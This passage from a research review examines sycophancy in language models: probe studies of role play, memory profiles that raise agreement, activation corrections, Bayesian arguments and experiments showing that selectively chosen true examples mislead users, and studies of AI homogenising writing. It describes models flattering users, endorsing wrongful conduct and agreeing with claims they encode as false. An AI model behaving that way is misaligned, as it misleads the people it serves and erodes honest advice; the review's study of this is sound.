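Lampinen and colleagues think the model is playing a role. Their best evidence comes from a script in which two language models argue about whether they are conscious. As Gemma processed the script, its representations swung back and forth with the speaker. If one side had persuaded the model, its representations should have stayed on that side.

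The same result complicates the idea that a conversation pulls a model towards its user. In the argument, the model's representations followed the role it was currently playing, even when that role opposed its partner's. A user would then pull the model closer only by giving it a role that shares the user's outlook, as people may do unintentionally when they ask a chatbot about its inner life. A partner's claims may also have an effect of their own. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites an experiment in which two language models worked together on a task and one model's assertion could shift the other's linear representation of whether a proposition was true.

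However, role play doesn't always move a truth probe this far. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin. They then tested false claims that the figure would have believed, such as the claim that an invisible "aether" carries light waves. A prompt alone made the model adopt the character's identity every time, but these claims stayed close to other false claims on the probe.

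Retraining the model on 300 answers given in character raised the claims' scores by only 0.05, on a scale where the average false statement is 0 and the average true one is 1. When the researchers had this model assert one of the claims and then asked "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", it stood by the claim only 14% of the time. It often backed down while still speaking as the character. More thorough character training raised the scores by 0.12, and that model stood by the claims 62% of the time. Sturgeon and colleagues take this as a sign that the more thorough training had begun to change what the model treats as true.

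Playing a role isn't enough to flip a truth probe, since the probe didn't flip on the aether when the model played Darwin. One possible reason is that the Darwin prompt mainly describes a character, while in Lampinen and colleagues' conversations the model itself makes the disputed claims turn after turn. The two groups also used different models and probes. And a truth probe may partly track how well a statement fits the text before it, as Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge. After several messages in praise of chakras, more praise fits well, even if nothing like a belief has changed. Training the probe on opposite day removes only one such confusion.

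A user in the middle of the conversation can't tell whether the model is playing a role or expressing a belief, because the answers are the same. The difference matters for repairing the damage. A role should weaken or disappear when someone challenges it or starts a new conversation, and the partial recovery after one self-critical exchange is consistent with that. A change made in training would persist across conversations.

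The researchers used only a few staged conversations and chose some of them because they were dramatic. The results show that a conversation can flip which statements a probe classifies as factual, but not how often this happens when people ask for help with an essay or a sick dog. Lampinen and colleagues also point out that asking the test question may change the role the model is playing. Because they measured the representations after the answer, they can't show that the shift caused Gemma to answer differently.

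### Two weeks of real conversations

In ordinary use, the context also often outlasts a single chat. Many chatbots keep a memory profile, a summary of what the user has revealed, and add it to later conversations. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) took its context from 38 students at American colleges, who used a chatbot running on GPT 4.1 Mini for two weeks in place of their usual ones. Each sent 90 messages on average, all in one continuous conversation.

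The researchers separated two kinds of sycophancy that people tend to lump together. Agreement sycophancy is excessive approval of the user. For example, a chatbot might tell a conservative student that they were right to snap at a flatmate. Perspective sycophancy is mirroring the user's perspective, which a model can do without praising or endorsing anything. It might explain tax policy to the same student in conservative terms.

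The test of agreement used ten everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum, all of them cases where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. In one, the poster had asked a friend to wear a hairnet while cooking. Five models gave advice on each conflict, and an answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o judged the answers and agreed with the majority of three human raters 81.5% of the time.

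Each model answered without any context, with a student's two-week conversation, with a memory profile distilled from that conversation, and with unrelated synthetic conversations of the same length. Changes are in percentage points:

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Synthetic conversations | Student's conversation | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 | +12 | +45 |
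| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | No clear change | No clear change | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 | +25 | No clear change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | −9 | No clear change | No clear change |

MIT News' *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* sums this up as a rise in four of the five models. The exception is GPT 5.1, the newest. The summary is right if either kind of user context counts, but neither kind alone raised agreement in all four. The figures are also regression estimates for participants who were neither men nor liberals. Adjusting for the actual mix of participants lowers Gemini's increase from 45 points to about 42, which still takes its share of sycophantic answers from 30% to more than 70%.

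The baseline rates depend on accepting Reddit's verdicts, and many people would side with the person who wanted the hairnet. The changes from baseline are more informative, because the conflicts stayed the same and only the context differed. Llama's figures are the least reliable because it produced gibberish with 38% of the students' conversations and 55% of the synthetic ones, which the researchers left out.

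Memory profiles had the largest effect in three models, but the profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and the raw conversations did not. Jain and colleagues suspect that such instructions may matter more than the information about the user. Two other results also suggest that a model needs little information about a user to agree with them more. Synthetic conversations, which contained nothing about the student, still raised agreement in three models. And in the two models the researchers checked, agreement had no clear relation to how accurately the model could describe the student's personality.

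### Mirroring needs an accurate guess

Perspective mirroring depended on what the model could work out about the user. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each proposed government policies on topics such as immigration and taxes, with and without a student's conversation as context. The students rated from 1 to 4 how closely each answer reflected their political views, and also rated how accurately each model had guessed those views. 45% of students rated Claude's guess as at least somewhat accurate, and 71% said the same of GPT 4.1 Mini's.

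Context alone did not significantly change how closely the answers reflected the students' views. But when the model's guess was very accurate, the ratings were about 0.4 points higher for Claude and 0.25 points higher for GPT 4.1 Mini than when the model had declined to guess.

Part of this may come from the raters. The analysis doesn't separate students whom a model understood well from students who generally give high ratings, or from students whose politics were already close to the model's default answers. For example, a model that guesses "pragmatic and moderate" is right about a moderate student, who may also like the standard policy proposal. It would help to know whether the same students gave equally high ratings to answers written without their context. The study also measured how close an answer felt to the student's views, which is sycophancy only if the closeness is excessive.

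Nobody probed the activations of these models, so it is unknown whether two weeks of questions about statistics homework and dinner shift representations the way the chakra script did. The behaviour suggests that more than one process is involved. Llama became more agreeable with any long context it could handle, while mirroring seems to require a user model that includes the user's politics.

### Adviser or opponent

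Knowing about a user can also make a model less deferential. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine models invented user profiles that included age, education and personality, without telling them how to use the profiles. Epistemic independence here means that a model keeps its own assessment whatever the user believes. Another model, GPT-4o mini, compared answers written with and without the profile, so a result of 50% means the profile made no difference.

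When people asked for personal advice, the answer with the profile was more emotionally validating in 66% of comparisons. But it accepted the user's framing more readily in only 27%, so the profile usually made models more likely to question that framing. In debates, the models first argued for a position and were then told that the user strongly agreed or disagreed. The answer with the profile was more open to the user's opinion in 70% of these comparisons. Neutral text had no such effect on the one model tested with it, so the extra length doesn't explain the result.

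Kelley and Riedl conclude that personalisation strengthens whatever behaviour suits the model's role. A model acting as an adviser uses the user's profile to diagnose the problem, while one acting as a debating partner uses it to get along with the user. This fits Lampinen and colleagues' emphasis on roles, but the two settings also used different questions and judging criteria. A cleaner test would keep the question the same and change only whether the user asks for advice or for a debate.

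Being open to a view is also very different from adopting it. Kelley and Riedl ran ten-round debates with a single model, which gave up its position more often as the rounds went on. Knowing the opponent's profile did not significantly speed this up, but having the opponent argue from personal experience that fitted the profile did. However, those opponents made different arguments, so the model may have been responding to the content of the arguments and not just to who was speaking.

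Kelley and Riedl used 250 conflicts from the same Reddit forum as Jain and colleagues. Their profiles made answers warmer and more hedged but didn't change how much blame the answers gave the user. Jain and colleagues' memory profiles did remove blame, but they came with an instruction to personalise. The studies also used different models and profiles, but the instruction is the easiest difference for a developer to change, and testing it separately would take little effort.

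### Encoding a view without adopting it

People can understand a view without agreeing with it. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses this distinction to separate empathy, which involves grasping how someone else sees a situation, from sycophancy, which merely echoes their view. Some evidence suggests that language models can also keep understanding separate from agreement. The probes in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* could estimate what a particular character believes, and the personalised advisers in Kelley and Riedl's study used information about the user to question the user's account.

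Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) found in *When Personalization Misleads* that a user's history can make a model get facts wrong that it would otherwise get right. They tested small open models on personal questions, which can only be answered from the user's history, and factual questions, which have the same answer for everybody.

Their remedy works on the activations. If h is the activation pattern for a question on its own and h′ is the pattern when the user's history comes first, then v = h′ − h is the shift that the history causes. A probe estimates the risk that this shift is spoiling a factual answer. If the risk is high, the system subtracts v, which takes the activations back to what they would have been without the history. A gentler version only nudges the activations along a fixed direction, towards factual answering or towards the user's history, depending on the estimated risk.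 The combined version nudges when the risk is low and subtracts when it is high. With Llama 3.1 8B and a stored user profile, the results were:

| Correction | Personal questions correct | Factual questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2% | 17.2% |
| Nudging only | 48.4% | 20.8% |
| Subtracting only | 37.6% | 80.8% |
| Combined | 46.4% | 75.2% |

The combined version recovers most of the factual accuracy with almost no loss in the personal answers. This is the most direct evidence so far that a design can limit the effect of a user's history on a model's factual answers. But Sun and colleagues built the test to expose such errors, so the 17.2% is not an estimate of how often they happen in everyday use. The method also requires access to a model's activations, which users of commercial chatbots don't have.

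Subtraction temporarily removes the user's influence on the model's answer. That is fine for a question about a capital city, but a child who thinks a whale is a fish needs an answer that is correct about whales and also takes the child's mistake into account. Removing the history would remove the information about that mistake. Sun and colleagues didn't test whether a model can keep a user's view separate from the facts while having both available for the same answer.

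Fixed probes and directions may also stop working as a conversation develops. Lampinen and colleagues pushed Gemma's activations in a direction that normally makes it answer "yes". After the chakra conversation, the push made Gemma lean towards "no", but after the consciousness conversation the push still worked roughly as intended. A safeguard tuned on short exchanges could therefore fail or backfire in some of the long conversations where it is most needed.

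Jain and colleagues suggest simpler measures that don't change the model itself. A system could use only the parts of its memory that are relevant to the question, show the user which parts it used, or let the user turn personalisation down. It could also answer the question again without any context and flag large differences. The second answer would take extra computing, and a difference alone wouldn't show which answer is better, since a good answer may depend on the user's history. The researchers haven't tested any of these ideas.

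Researchers could test this directly by giving a model a long conversation history from a user who holds a known false belief, then asking it three things: what the user believes, what is true, and how it would explain the matter to this user. A model that correctly reports the user's belief but also presents it as true has adopted it. If the model answers the first two questions correctly but gives an explanation that would suit anybody, it has kept the user's belief separate from the truth but hasn't used it to tailor the explanation. Repeating the questions after 10, 50 and 100 messages would show whether a model that initially distinguishes the user's belief from the truth still does so later.

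## What agreeable AI does to a user's search for the truth

A model that distinguishes a user's beliefs from the facts can still mislead the user through its choice of which facts to mention. Someone who suspects that films are getting longer might ask a chatbot for examples and receive five recent epics. The examples are accurate, but they are almost no evidence that films in general are getting longer. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) argues that this kind of help would mislead even a perfectly rational user who takes the examples as independent evidence.

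### True examples that mislead

The ideal user in the argument follows Bayes' rule. To update a belief, the user multiplies each hypothesis's probability before the new evidence by the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

Suppose a user sees the numbers 2-4-6 and wants to find the rule behind them. The user considers two rules and gives each a 50% chance. In this example, with invented counts, the narrow rule, "even numbers rising by 2", allows 10 triples. The broad rule, "all even", is the true one and allows 100 triples, including those 10. The user proposes the narrow rule, and the chatbot replies with another triple that fits it, 8-10-12.

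A random draw would produce this triple 1 time in 10 under the narrow rule and 1 time in 100 under the broad one. The narrow rule is now ten times as likely, so the user's belief in it rises from 50% to 91%. A second triple of the same kind raises it to 99%. Both triples satisfy the true rule, so the chatbot has not lied. If it had drawn triples at random from the true rule, each would have had a 90% chance of refuting the narrow rule.

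The user's only mistake is about where the examples come from. A user who knew that the chatbot always picks a triple to fit the narrow rule would expect 8-10-12 equally often whichever rule was true, so they would stay at 50%.

Users as a group make no progress either. Suppose that many people start with these beliefs, half propose each rule, and the chatbot draws a triple at random from whichever rule a person proposed:

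| Rule proposed | Triple received | Share of users | Belief in the narrow rule afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Fits both rules | 50% | 91% |
| Broad | Fits both rules | 5% | 91% |
| Broad | Fits only the broad rule | 45% | 0% |

The average belief in the narrow rule is 55% of 91%, which is 50%, exactly where it started. Triples drawn from the true rule for everybody would have brought it down to 9%. Batista and Griffiths prove the general result, which in simplified notation is

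Σ p(h | d) × [Σ p(d | h\*) p(h\*)] = p(h)

where h is any hypothesis, h\* is the one a user proposes and d is the example they receive. The outer sum runs over examples and the inner one over proposals. The part in brackets is how often users receive each example. Because they propose hypotheses in proportion to their beliefs, it is also how often those beliefs predict the example, and evidence that arrives exactly as often as expected cannot shift beliefs on average. Individuals still become more certain. Someone who sticks to one proposal will eventually be almost sure of it, and whether they are right depends on their first guess.

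The average could also get worse. If everyone began 60% confident in the narrow rule and proposed whichever rule they thought more likely, one confirming triple would raise everyone's confidence in the narrow rule to 94%.

### Guessing a rule with GPT-5.1

Batista and Griffiths tested the argument on 557 people with a version of a task that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. In Wason's task, people proposed triples themselves and mostly chose ones that fitted their own hypothesis. Here OpenAI's GPT-5.1 supplied the triples. Everyone started with 2-4-6, and the true rule was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, people saw a triple, stated a rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. The five groups differed only in the chatbot's instructions:

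| The chatbot's instructions | Found the rule | Change in confidence, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Show random even numbers from a fixed list | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Break the user's rule but satisfy the true one | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Praise and validate the user | 11.8% | – |
| Fit both the user's rule and the true one | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default (run the task, with no guidance on triples) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

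(The text of the paper gives no confidence figure for the group that received praise.)

People who saw random triples found the rule five times as often as those with the default chatbot, which is the experiment's clearest result. The difference between confirming and disconfirming triples was not statistically significant (p = 0.14), so the experiment doesn't show that contradicting people helps them find the truth. People who saw disconfirming triples did find the rule more often than those with the default chatbot, but that difference was only narrowly significant (p = 0.043 on a one-sided test).

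Disconfirming triples may have helped so little partly because they could be too regular. The paper's example, 2-8-14, refutes "rising by 2", but its numbers still rise in equal steps, so a user can move to a slightly broader rule that is still too narrow. A jumble of even numbers, by contrast, rules out many patterns at once.

In the random group, 16.1% dropped out before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those who saw confirming triples. If the most frustrated people left, the confidence figures for the two groups are not fully comparable. The discovery rates are less vulnerable to dropout. Even if a fifth of the random group had left and all of them would have failed, the group's discovery rate would still be about 24%.

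Confidence fell sharply in the random group, and this was mostly appropriate, since about 70% of those who finished had the wrong rule. Novices improved in a similar way when they learned from a cautious AI to be less certain about blood cells. But people who were given confirming triples and never found the rule became 10.5 points more confident.

Batista and Griffiths conclude that an ordinary chatbot affects people much as a deliberately confirming one does. Their equivalence test for discovery only weakly supports this, because its margin of about 12 percentage points is wide for discovery rates of 6% and 8%. Flattery doesn't seem to explain why people failed to find the rule. The group that received praise found it somewhat more often than the default group, although the paper reports no test of that difference. This fits the mathematical argument, in which the damage comes from the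 choice of examples, not the chatbot's manner.

### Users who know about the problem

In the example with two rules, a user who knew exactly how the chatbot picked its triples wasn't misled. Real users don't know how agreeable their chatbot is and have to work it out from its replies. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated this situation in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* to try to explain why some people become convinced of outlandish ideas over long conversations with a chatbot.

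Their simulated user is unsure whether a claim, such as "vaccines are safe", is true. In each round, the user states an opinion, and the chatbot has two facts it could mention. Each fact has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth. An impartial chatbot picks a fact at random, while an agreeable chatbot that never lies picks whichever fact better supports the user's opinion.

When the user states the false view, the agreeable chatbot has at least one supporting fact 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), whereas a fact picked at random would support that view only 40% of the time. When the user states the true view, it has a supporting fact 84% of the time. Suppose that the user takes the facts for random ones, and let q be their belief in the false view. The average push towards the truth is then proportional to

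0.68 × (1 − q) − 0.28 × q

where 0.68 is 84% minus 16%, and 0.28 is 64% minus 36%. The result turns negative when q passes about 0.71. From then on, a chatbot that mentions only true facts pushes the user further from the truth on average.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each setting and counted how often the user became 99% sure of the false view. Even when only 10% of replies were agreeable, this happened significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. It happened less often when the chatbot could state only true facts, and when the user knew exactly how an agreeable chatbot works and had to infer only how agreeable it was. But the problem persisted even with both measures together. Informed users were misled more often by selected truths than by made-up evidence, probably because selection is harder to detect. The simulation shows that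 careful reasoning is not a complete defence, but it can't be used to estimate how often real conversations go wrong in this way.

### Advice about real conflicts

People often ask chatbots about matters where the truth is less clear than in a number game, such as who was to blame for a quarrel. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the action in 39% of cases, and the models' average was 48 percentage points higher. The models also endorsed 51% of actions that readers of a Reddit forum had judged wrong, and 47% of actions in a set involving deception, illegality or other harm.

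The paper summarises these results as AI affirming users 49% more often than humans did. That number appears to be the average of the three figures, so it is better read as a gap of 49 percentage points. The rates for general advice and harmful actions are based only on answers that clearly took a side. For general advice, that was about 885 of a typical model's 3,027 answers.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict from the Reddit forum and read one answer, which either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight turns with a chatbot that was either agreeable or critical. The table gives the difference that the agreeable version made on scales from 1 to 7:

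| | Imagined conflicts (two experiments) | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 and +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.45 and −1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict, and 75% apologised or admitted fault after critical answers, compared with 50% after agreeable ones. The effect on their judgments was about the same whether the answer sounded warm or mechanical, and whether they thought it came from a person or an AI.

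People still preferred the agreeable answers, rating them 9–15% higher in quality. They also trusted the agreeable AI more and were about 13% more willing to use it again. Its answers were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so here too the user may have lacked the evidence most likely to change their mind.

The experiments compared agreement with criticism, without a neutral condition, so some of the difference may come from critical answers lowering people's opinion of their own conduct. Cheng and colleagues report that people often took "neutral" answers as approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by using a second pass of the model to remove affirming language from the neutral answers. Among 1,099 people, one conversation with an agreeable AI did not lead them to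 blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a neutral conversation did. In a separate three-week study, users of the agreeable AI were no more certain of their views than users of the neutral one. Neither result directly contradicts the *Science* paper, because blaming someone else is not the same as thinking oneself right, but they suggest that the effect of agreement alone is smaller than the table implies.

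The study of real conflicts also can't show that agreeable AI took people further from the truth, because nobody established who had been in the right. The critical chatbot may have unfairly criticized some participants who had behaved well. When nobody knows who was right, researchers can still compare a model's own verdicts. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) describes a procedure in which a model first judges a Reddit post as an outside observer and then answers the same post as though its author had sent it. If the second verdict is kinder, the model is adjusting to its audience.

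### What users notice

The word "sycophancy" suggests an attempt to win someone's favour. In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers seldom check how users perceive the behaviour. They identified five common ways of measuring sycophancy, such as asking a model "Are you sure?" or telling it that the user holds some opinion, but none of the studies they reviewed measured users' perceptions. They recommend plainer terms, such as "agreeableness bias", for studies that don't measure these perceptions.

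Researchers have since begun to fill this gap. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) develops and validates a scale for measuring sycophancy. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (Yu and Rau, 2026), people rated answers with five degrees of validation. Trust and perceived competence were highest at intermediate levels, so people do rate an AI lower when it validates too much. Language models put the five levels in the same order as people, but their ratings were calibrated differently. Studies that use a model as the judge therefore need to check its ratings against people's, as Cheng and colleagues did when they used a model to measure endorsement in the *Science* paper.

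Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested the same versions of GPT-5.4-mini on standard benchmarks and with about 400 people. When a simulated user kept challenging its answers, a version told to put accuracy first ended up correct on 81.9% of questions, compared with 59.6% for the default version and 8.7% for one told to agree with the user. But when people discussed policies such as a four-day working week, they found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and trusted it less than the default. Making the default more sycophantic did not improve its ratings, perhaps because it was already agreeable enough.

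The accurate version may simply have sounded colder, since its instructions changed its tone as well as its willingness to disagree. The versions did not differ in how often people changed their opinions, which happened in about 37% of discussions. The accurate version lowered people's confidence in 13.9% of discussions, compared with 3.6% for the default, but the evidence for an overall difference between versions was borderline.

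Batzner and colleagues are right that "sycophancy" covers too many things, but asking users what they perceive would miss some of the most important cases. Participants in the *Science* experiments often called the agreeable answers "objective" or "fair". In the number game, the triple 8-10-12 contains no flattery. Studies therefore need to measure what users come to believe as well as how they perceive the answers.

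Some users notice when their chatbot agrees too readily. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, analysed Reddit discussions and found that users submitted deliberately weak business ideas to test for this, put the same question to another model, or asked it again with a different slant. Some also learned to word their questions without revealing the answer they hoped for. These are sensible responses to the problem Batista and Griffiths describe, because a chatbot can't tailor evidence to a hypothesis that the user's questions don't reveal. Other users welcomed the agreement, especially when they were isolated or recovering from trauma and wanted support more than a second opinion.

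### Agreement without a shared view

These studies are about agreement and the selection of evidence, and none of them measured representational alignment. The number game separates encoding a user's view from agreeing with it. GPT-5.1 had to take account of the user's proposed rule to produce either a confirming or a disconfirming triple, and the two groups received different evidence because of how the chatbot used that rule.

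There is also evidence from models' activations that they can agree with a claim without representing it as true. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) examined activations when models agreed with true claims and with false ones, such as 18 − 12 = 5. They used only questions the model answered correctly when the user expressed no opinion. In the early layers of the main model, the two kinds of agreement lay along almost the same direction (a cosine of 0.99). By layer 25 the directions were nearly unrelated (0.07), though they moved somewhat closer again in the last layers. Pushing the activations along the direction for false agreement made the model accept more false claims but hardly changed its agreement with true ones.

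The two kinds of agreement differ only in whether the claim is true, so the later layers may just be separating truth from falsehood. Even then, the model would still be encoding 18 − 12 = 5 as an error while repeating it to the user. The separation may not be so clean in general. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports that a direction meant to isolate sycophancy captured agreement of every kind. These short exchanges are also weak evidence about long ones, which can make models more agreeable. The conversation about chakras even changed which answers a probe classified as factual.

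A sycophantic model may encode more about what its user wants than about how the user sees the world. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked models to describe the people sending them messages. When the messages were about personal conflicts, the most common two-word phrase in the descriptions was "seeking validation". The researchers also trained probes to find such assumptions in the activations of two Llama models, and weakening the assumptions made the answers less validating. The assumptions were often wrong. For the same set of Reddit questions, people thought the asker wanted reassurance or emotional support in 68% of cases if another person was answering, but in only 54% if an AI was.

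Feeling understood is no better evidence of a shared view. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try an agreeable, a neutral and a challenging AI, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the agreeable one. They were more likely than people who chose the others to say that the agreeable AI had understood them best, but no more likely to say that its advice was the most useful. The agreeable AI had the same general instructions for everyone and no memory of earlier conversations, but it could make people feel understood by affirming whatever they said.

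A shared representation could still do harm even if the model didn't defer to the user. After seeing 2-4-6, a person may think of 8-10-12 as the natural next example, and a model that organises number patterns the same way may choose it too. This could account for part of the default chatbot's poor result. Batista and Griffiths could check by having GPT-5.1 choose its triples before the user proposes a rule. If it still chose mostly tidy sequences like 8-10-12, making it less agreeable would not help much, and users would need examples from a source that doesn't share their sense of what is typical.

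## Whether people who use the same models come to think alike

A user may miss a better example when a chatbot's examples of what is typical match the user's own. Millions of people who take their examples from the same few chatbots may also become more alike. To test this, researchers have to compare people with one another, and the results depend heavily on what they compare.

### Four things that could converge

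Suppose two journalists use the same chatbot to write about wolves returning to a farming region. Their articles might contain similar sentences (style) or propose the same scheme for compensating farmers (ideas). Both journalists might come to favour a cull (opinions). Months later, working without the chatbot, both might think of wolves more as pests than as relatives of dogs (concepts). Any of these could happen without the others. Only the last is a change in how the journalists represent wolves, and it is the hardest to study because researchers have to test people after they have stopped using the AI.

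Influencing people doesn't always make them more alike, either. Suppose that a model pulls everyone a share k of the way from their own position x towards a position t:

x′ = x + k(t − x)

If a model moves each person a fraction k of the way toward the same position, two people who start 10 points apart end up 10 × (1 − k) points apart, or 9 if k is 0.1. But if the model moves everyone the same number of points in the same direction, they stay 10 points apart even though the average has changed. Readers can't distinguish these cases if a study reports only the average.

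### The argument for convergence

In *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025), Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani argue that language models are making people's writing, outlooks and reasoning less varied. The paper appeared in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in March 2026.

They describe roughly this chain of causes. The text that models learn from over-represents some languages and cultures. Training a model to predict the next word favours common phrasings and ideas over rare ones, and post-training reduces the variety further. People in many places use the same few models, so they receive similar suggestions just when they are forming their own ideas, and they often accept one that seems good enough. Over time, they may come to see the models' habits as the normal way to write or argue. Step-by-step explanation, for example, might replace more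 intuitive ways of solving a problem. Grimmett reports in *AI may be making us think and write more alike* that Sourati also expects people who don't use the models to feel pressure to sound like those who do.

People who use the same models may be converging on the habits of particular cultures rather than on a neutral middle. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani cite an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which Indian participants wrote about subjects such as food with a model's help. Their essays became more like those of American participants and lost local details such as rituals.

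The early steps in the chain have good support. A single model gives less varied answers than a group of people does, and different models also give similar answers to one another. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which Wenger and Kenett gave verbal creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people. On most tests, each model did about as well as the average person or slightly better, but the models' answers were much more alike than the people's. Switching to another company's chatbot may therefore do little to restore variety.

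It is much less certain that people who get the same suggestions come to think alike. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani give a good example of what people could lose. Menominee children in the United States often grouped animals by ecological relationships, such as a shared habitat, while European-American children tended to group them by biological category. This is a difference in representation that researchers could measure with RSA. But the paper reports no experiment in which using a model changed how people group things. It lists the long-term effects on reasoning as an open question because no studies follow users over time.

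### More uniform style

The largest study of style is *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), by Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, which appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. It covers more than 880,000 texts, and the researchers used about 778,000 of them to track writing over time. They scored the complexity of each text's writing and calculated how much the scores varied each month, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They also used a detection program to estimate what share of each month's texts came from AI.

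| | Computer science abstracts | Reddit stories | Local news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation before ChatGPT | Falling | No clear trend | Rising slightly |
| Immediate change at release | None detected | None detected | Sharp drop |
| Trend afterwards | Turned further downward | Turned downward | Turned downward (p = 0.049) |
| Earlier AI use predicted variation | Yes (p = 0.036) | Yes (p = 0.002) | No clear relation (p = 0.114) |

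The immediate drop occurred only in local news, where the link with AI use was weakest, although the paper's discussion and SCIMEX's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026) both describe an immediate shock as well as a gradual decline. A sudden drop is also odd for a tool that people needed time to adopt, so something else may have changed at the news site. The researchers suggest that editorial standards may protect news from AI's influence, but they chose this site partly because its reporters write without much central control.

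The abstracts were already becoming more uniform before ChatGPT, so AI can explain at most the faster decline in variation afterwards. The best evidence in the time series is the relation between AI use and later variation. The researchers tested it with a Granger test, which measures whether past AI use improves a prediction of this month's variation that already uses past variation. A positive result could mean that AI use caused the decline, but anything that rises along with AI use, such as a change in who posts, could produce the same result. The Reddit result is also fragile because the test used the previous 20 months of both series to predict each month, which left few observations to check the prediction against in only 83 months of data.

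The same researchers also ran an experiment, which provides stronger evidence of a cause. They took 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT and had GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 70B rephrase them or correct their grammar. Variation in complexity fell significantly in 10 of the 12 combinations of model, source and instruction, by about a fifth to a half. It rose when Llama corrected the abstracts. Rewriting with these models therefore makes style more uniform. How much it changes writing in general depends on how often people use the models and how many of the changes they accept.

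Rewriting also removed clues about the authors. Programs trained to predict traits such as age, personality and political affiliation from the original texts did worse on the rewritten ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the score for age group fell from 0.351 to 0.260, barely above the 0.244 expected from guessing. Part of this decline may be because the programs had never seen text edited by AI. After rewriting, the programs also classified authors more often as older, as male and as Democrats, though the authors themselves had not changed.

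### Edits that change the argument

In the 880,000-text study, rewriting left the meaning largely intact. In 87% of comparisons, the original and rewritten texts scored above 0.95 out of 1 for similarity in meaning. But a text's conclusion can change even if its topic and most of its content stay the same.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found such changes in 86 essays about self-driving cars, which university students had written in 2021 and then revised after feedback from an expert. The researchers gave the first drafts and the same feedback to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with instructions that ranged from revising the essay generally to correcting only its grammar. One student had argued that America was not ready for the cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Anthropic's Claude Haiku, asked to correct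 the grammar, reversed the claim by writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but kept the conclusion that America was not ready.

When the students revised their own essays, the meaning shifted a little, in various directions. The models' revisions shifted it much further and in a common direction, regardless of the model. Abdulhai and colleagues also report that the essays revised by models were less diverse, which a common shift alone would not cause. These essays ended up in a region of the map of meanings where none of the students' essays had been.

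In another part of the study, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use GPT-4o mini as they liked. Extensive use of the model was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took no side. However, participants chose how much to use it, and those without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let it write the essay. Heavy users also said that the writing was less creative and not in their own voice, so the essays may not have reflected what they thought.

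Of the 55 people with access to the model, 28 generated less than 40% of their text with it, including 12 who didn't let it write any of their essay. A study in which a model rewrites every text will therefore overstate the effect on a population where many people use a model only to look something up or get criticism.

Models may also change the standards people use to judge things. Abdulhai and colleagues examined reviews of papers submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference. Another analysis had classified 21% of the reviews as generated or heavily edited by AI. Those reviews gave scores one point higher on average than the others and put less weight on the clarity and significance of the research. The comparison is observational, so reviewers who rely on AI may differ from the rest in other ways. But the reviews inform real decisions, and the same shift in many of them could change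 which papers a conference accepts.

### Better stories that resemble one another

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, made the conflict between individual quality and collective variety well known through an experiment with short stories. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group wrote alone, a second could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence starting idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing that some writers had been offered AI ideas.

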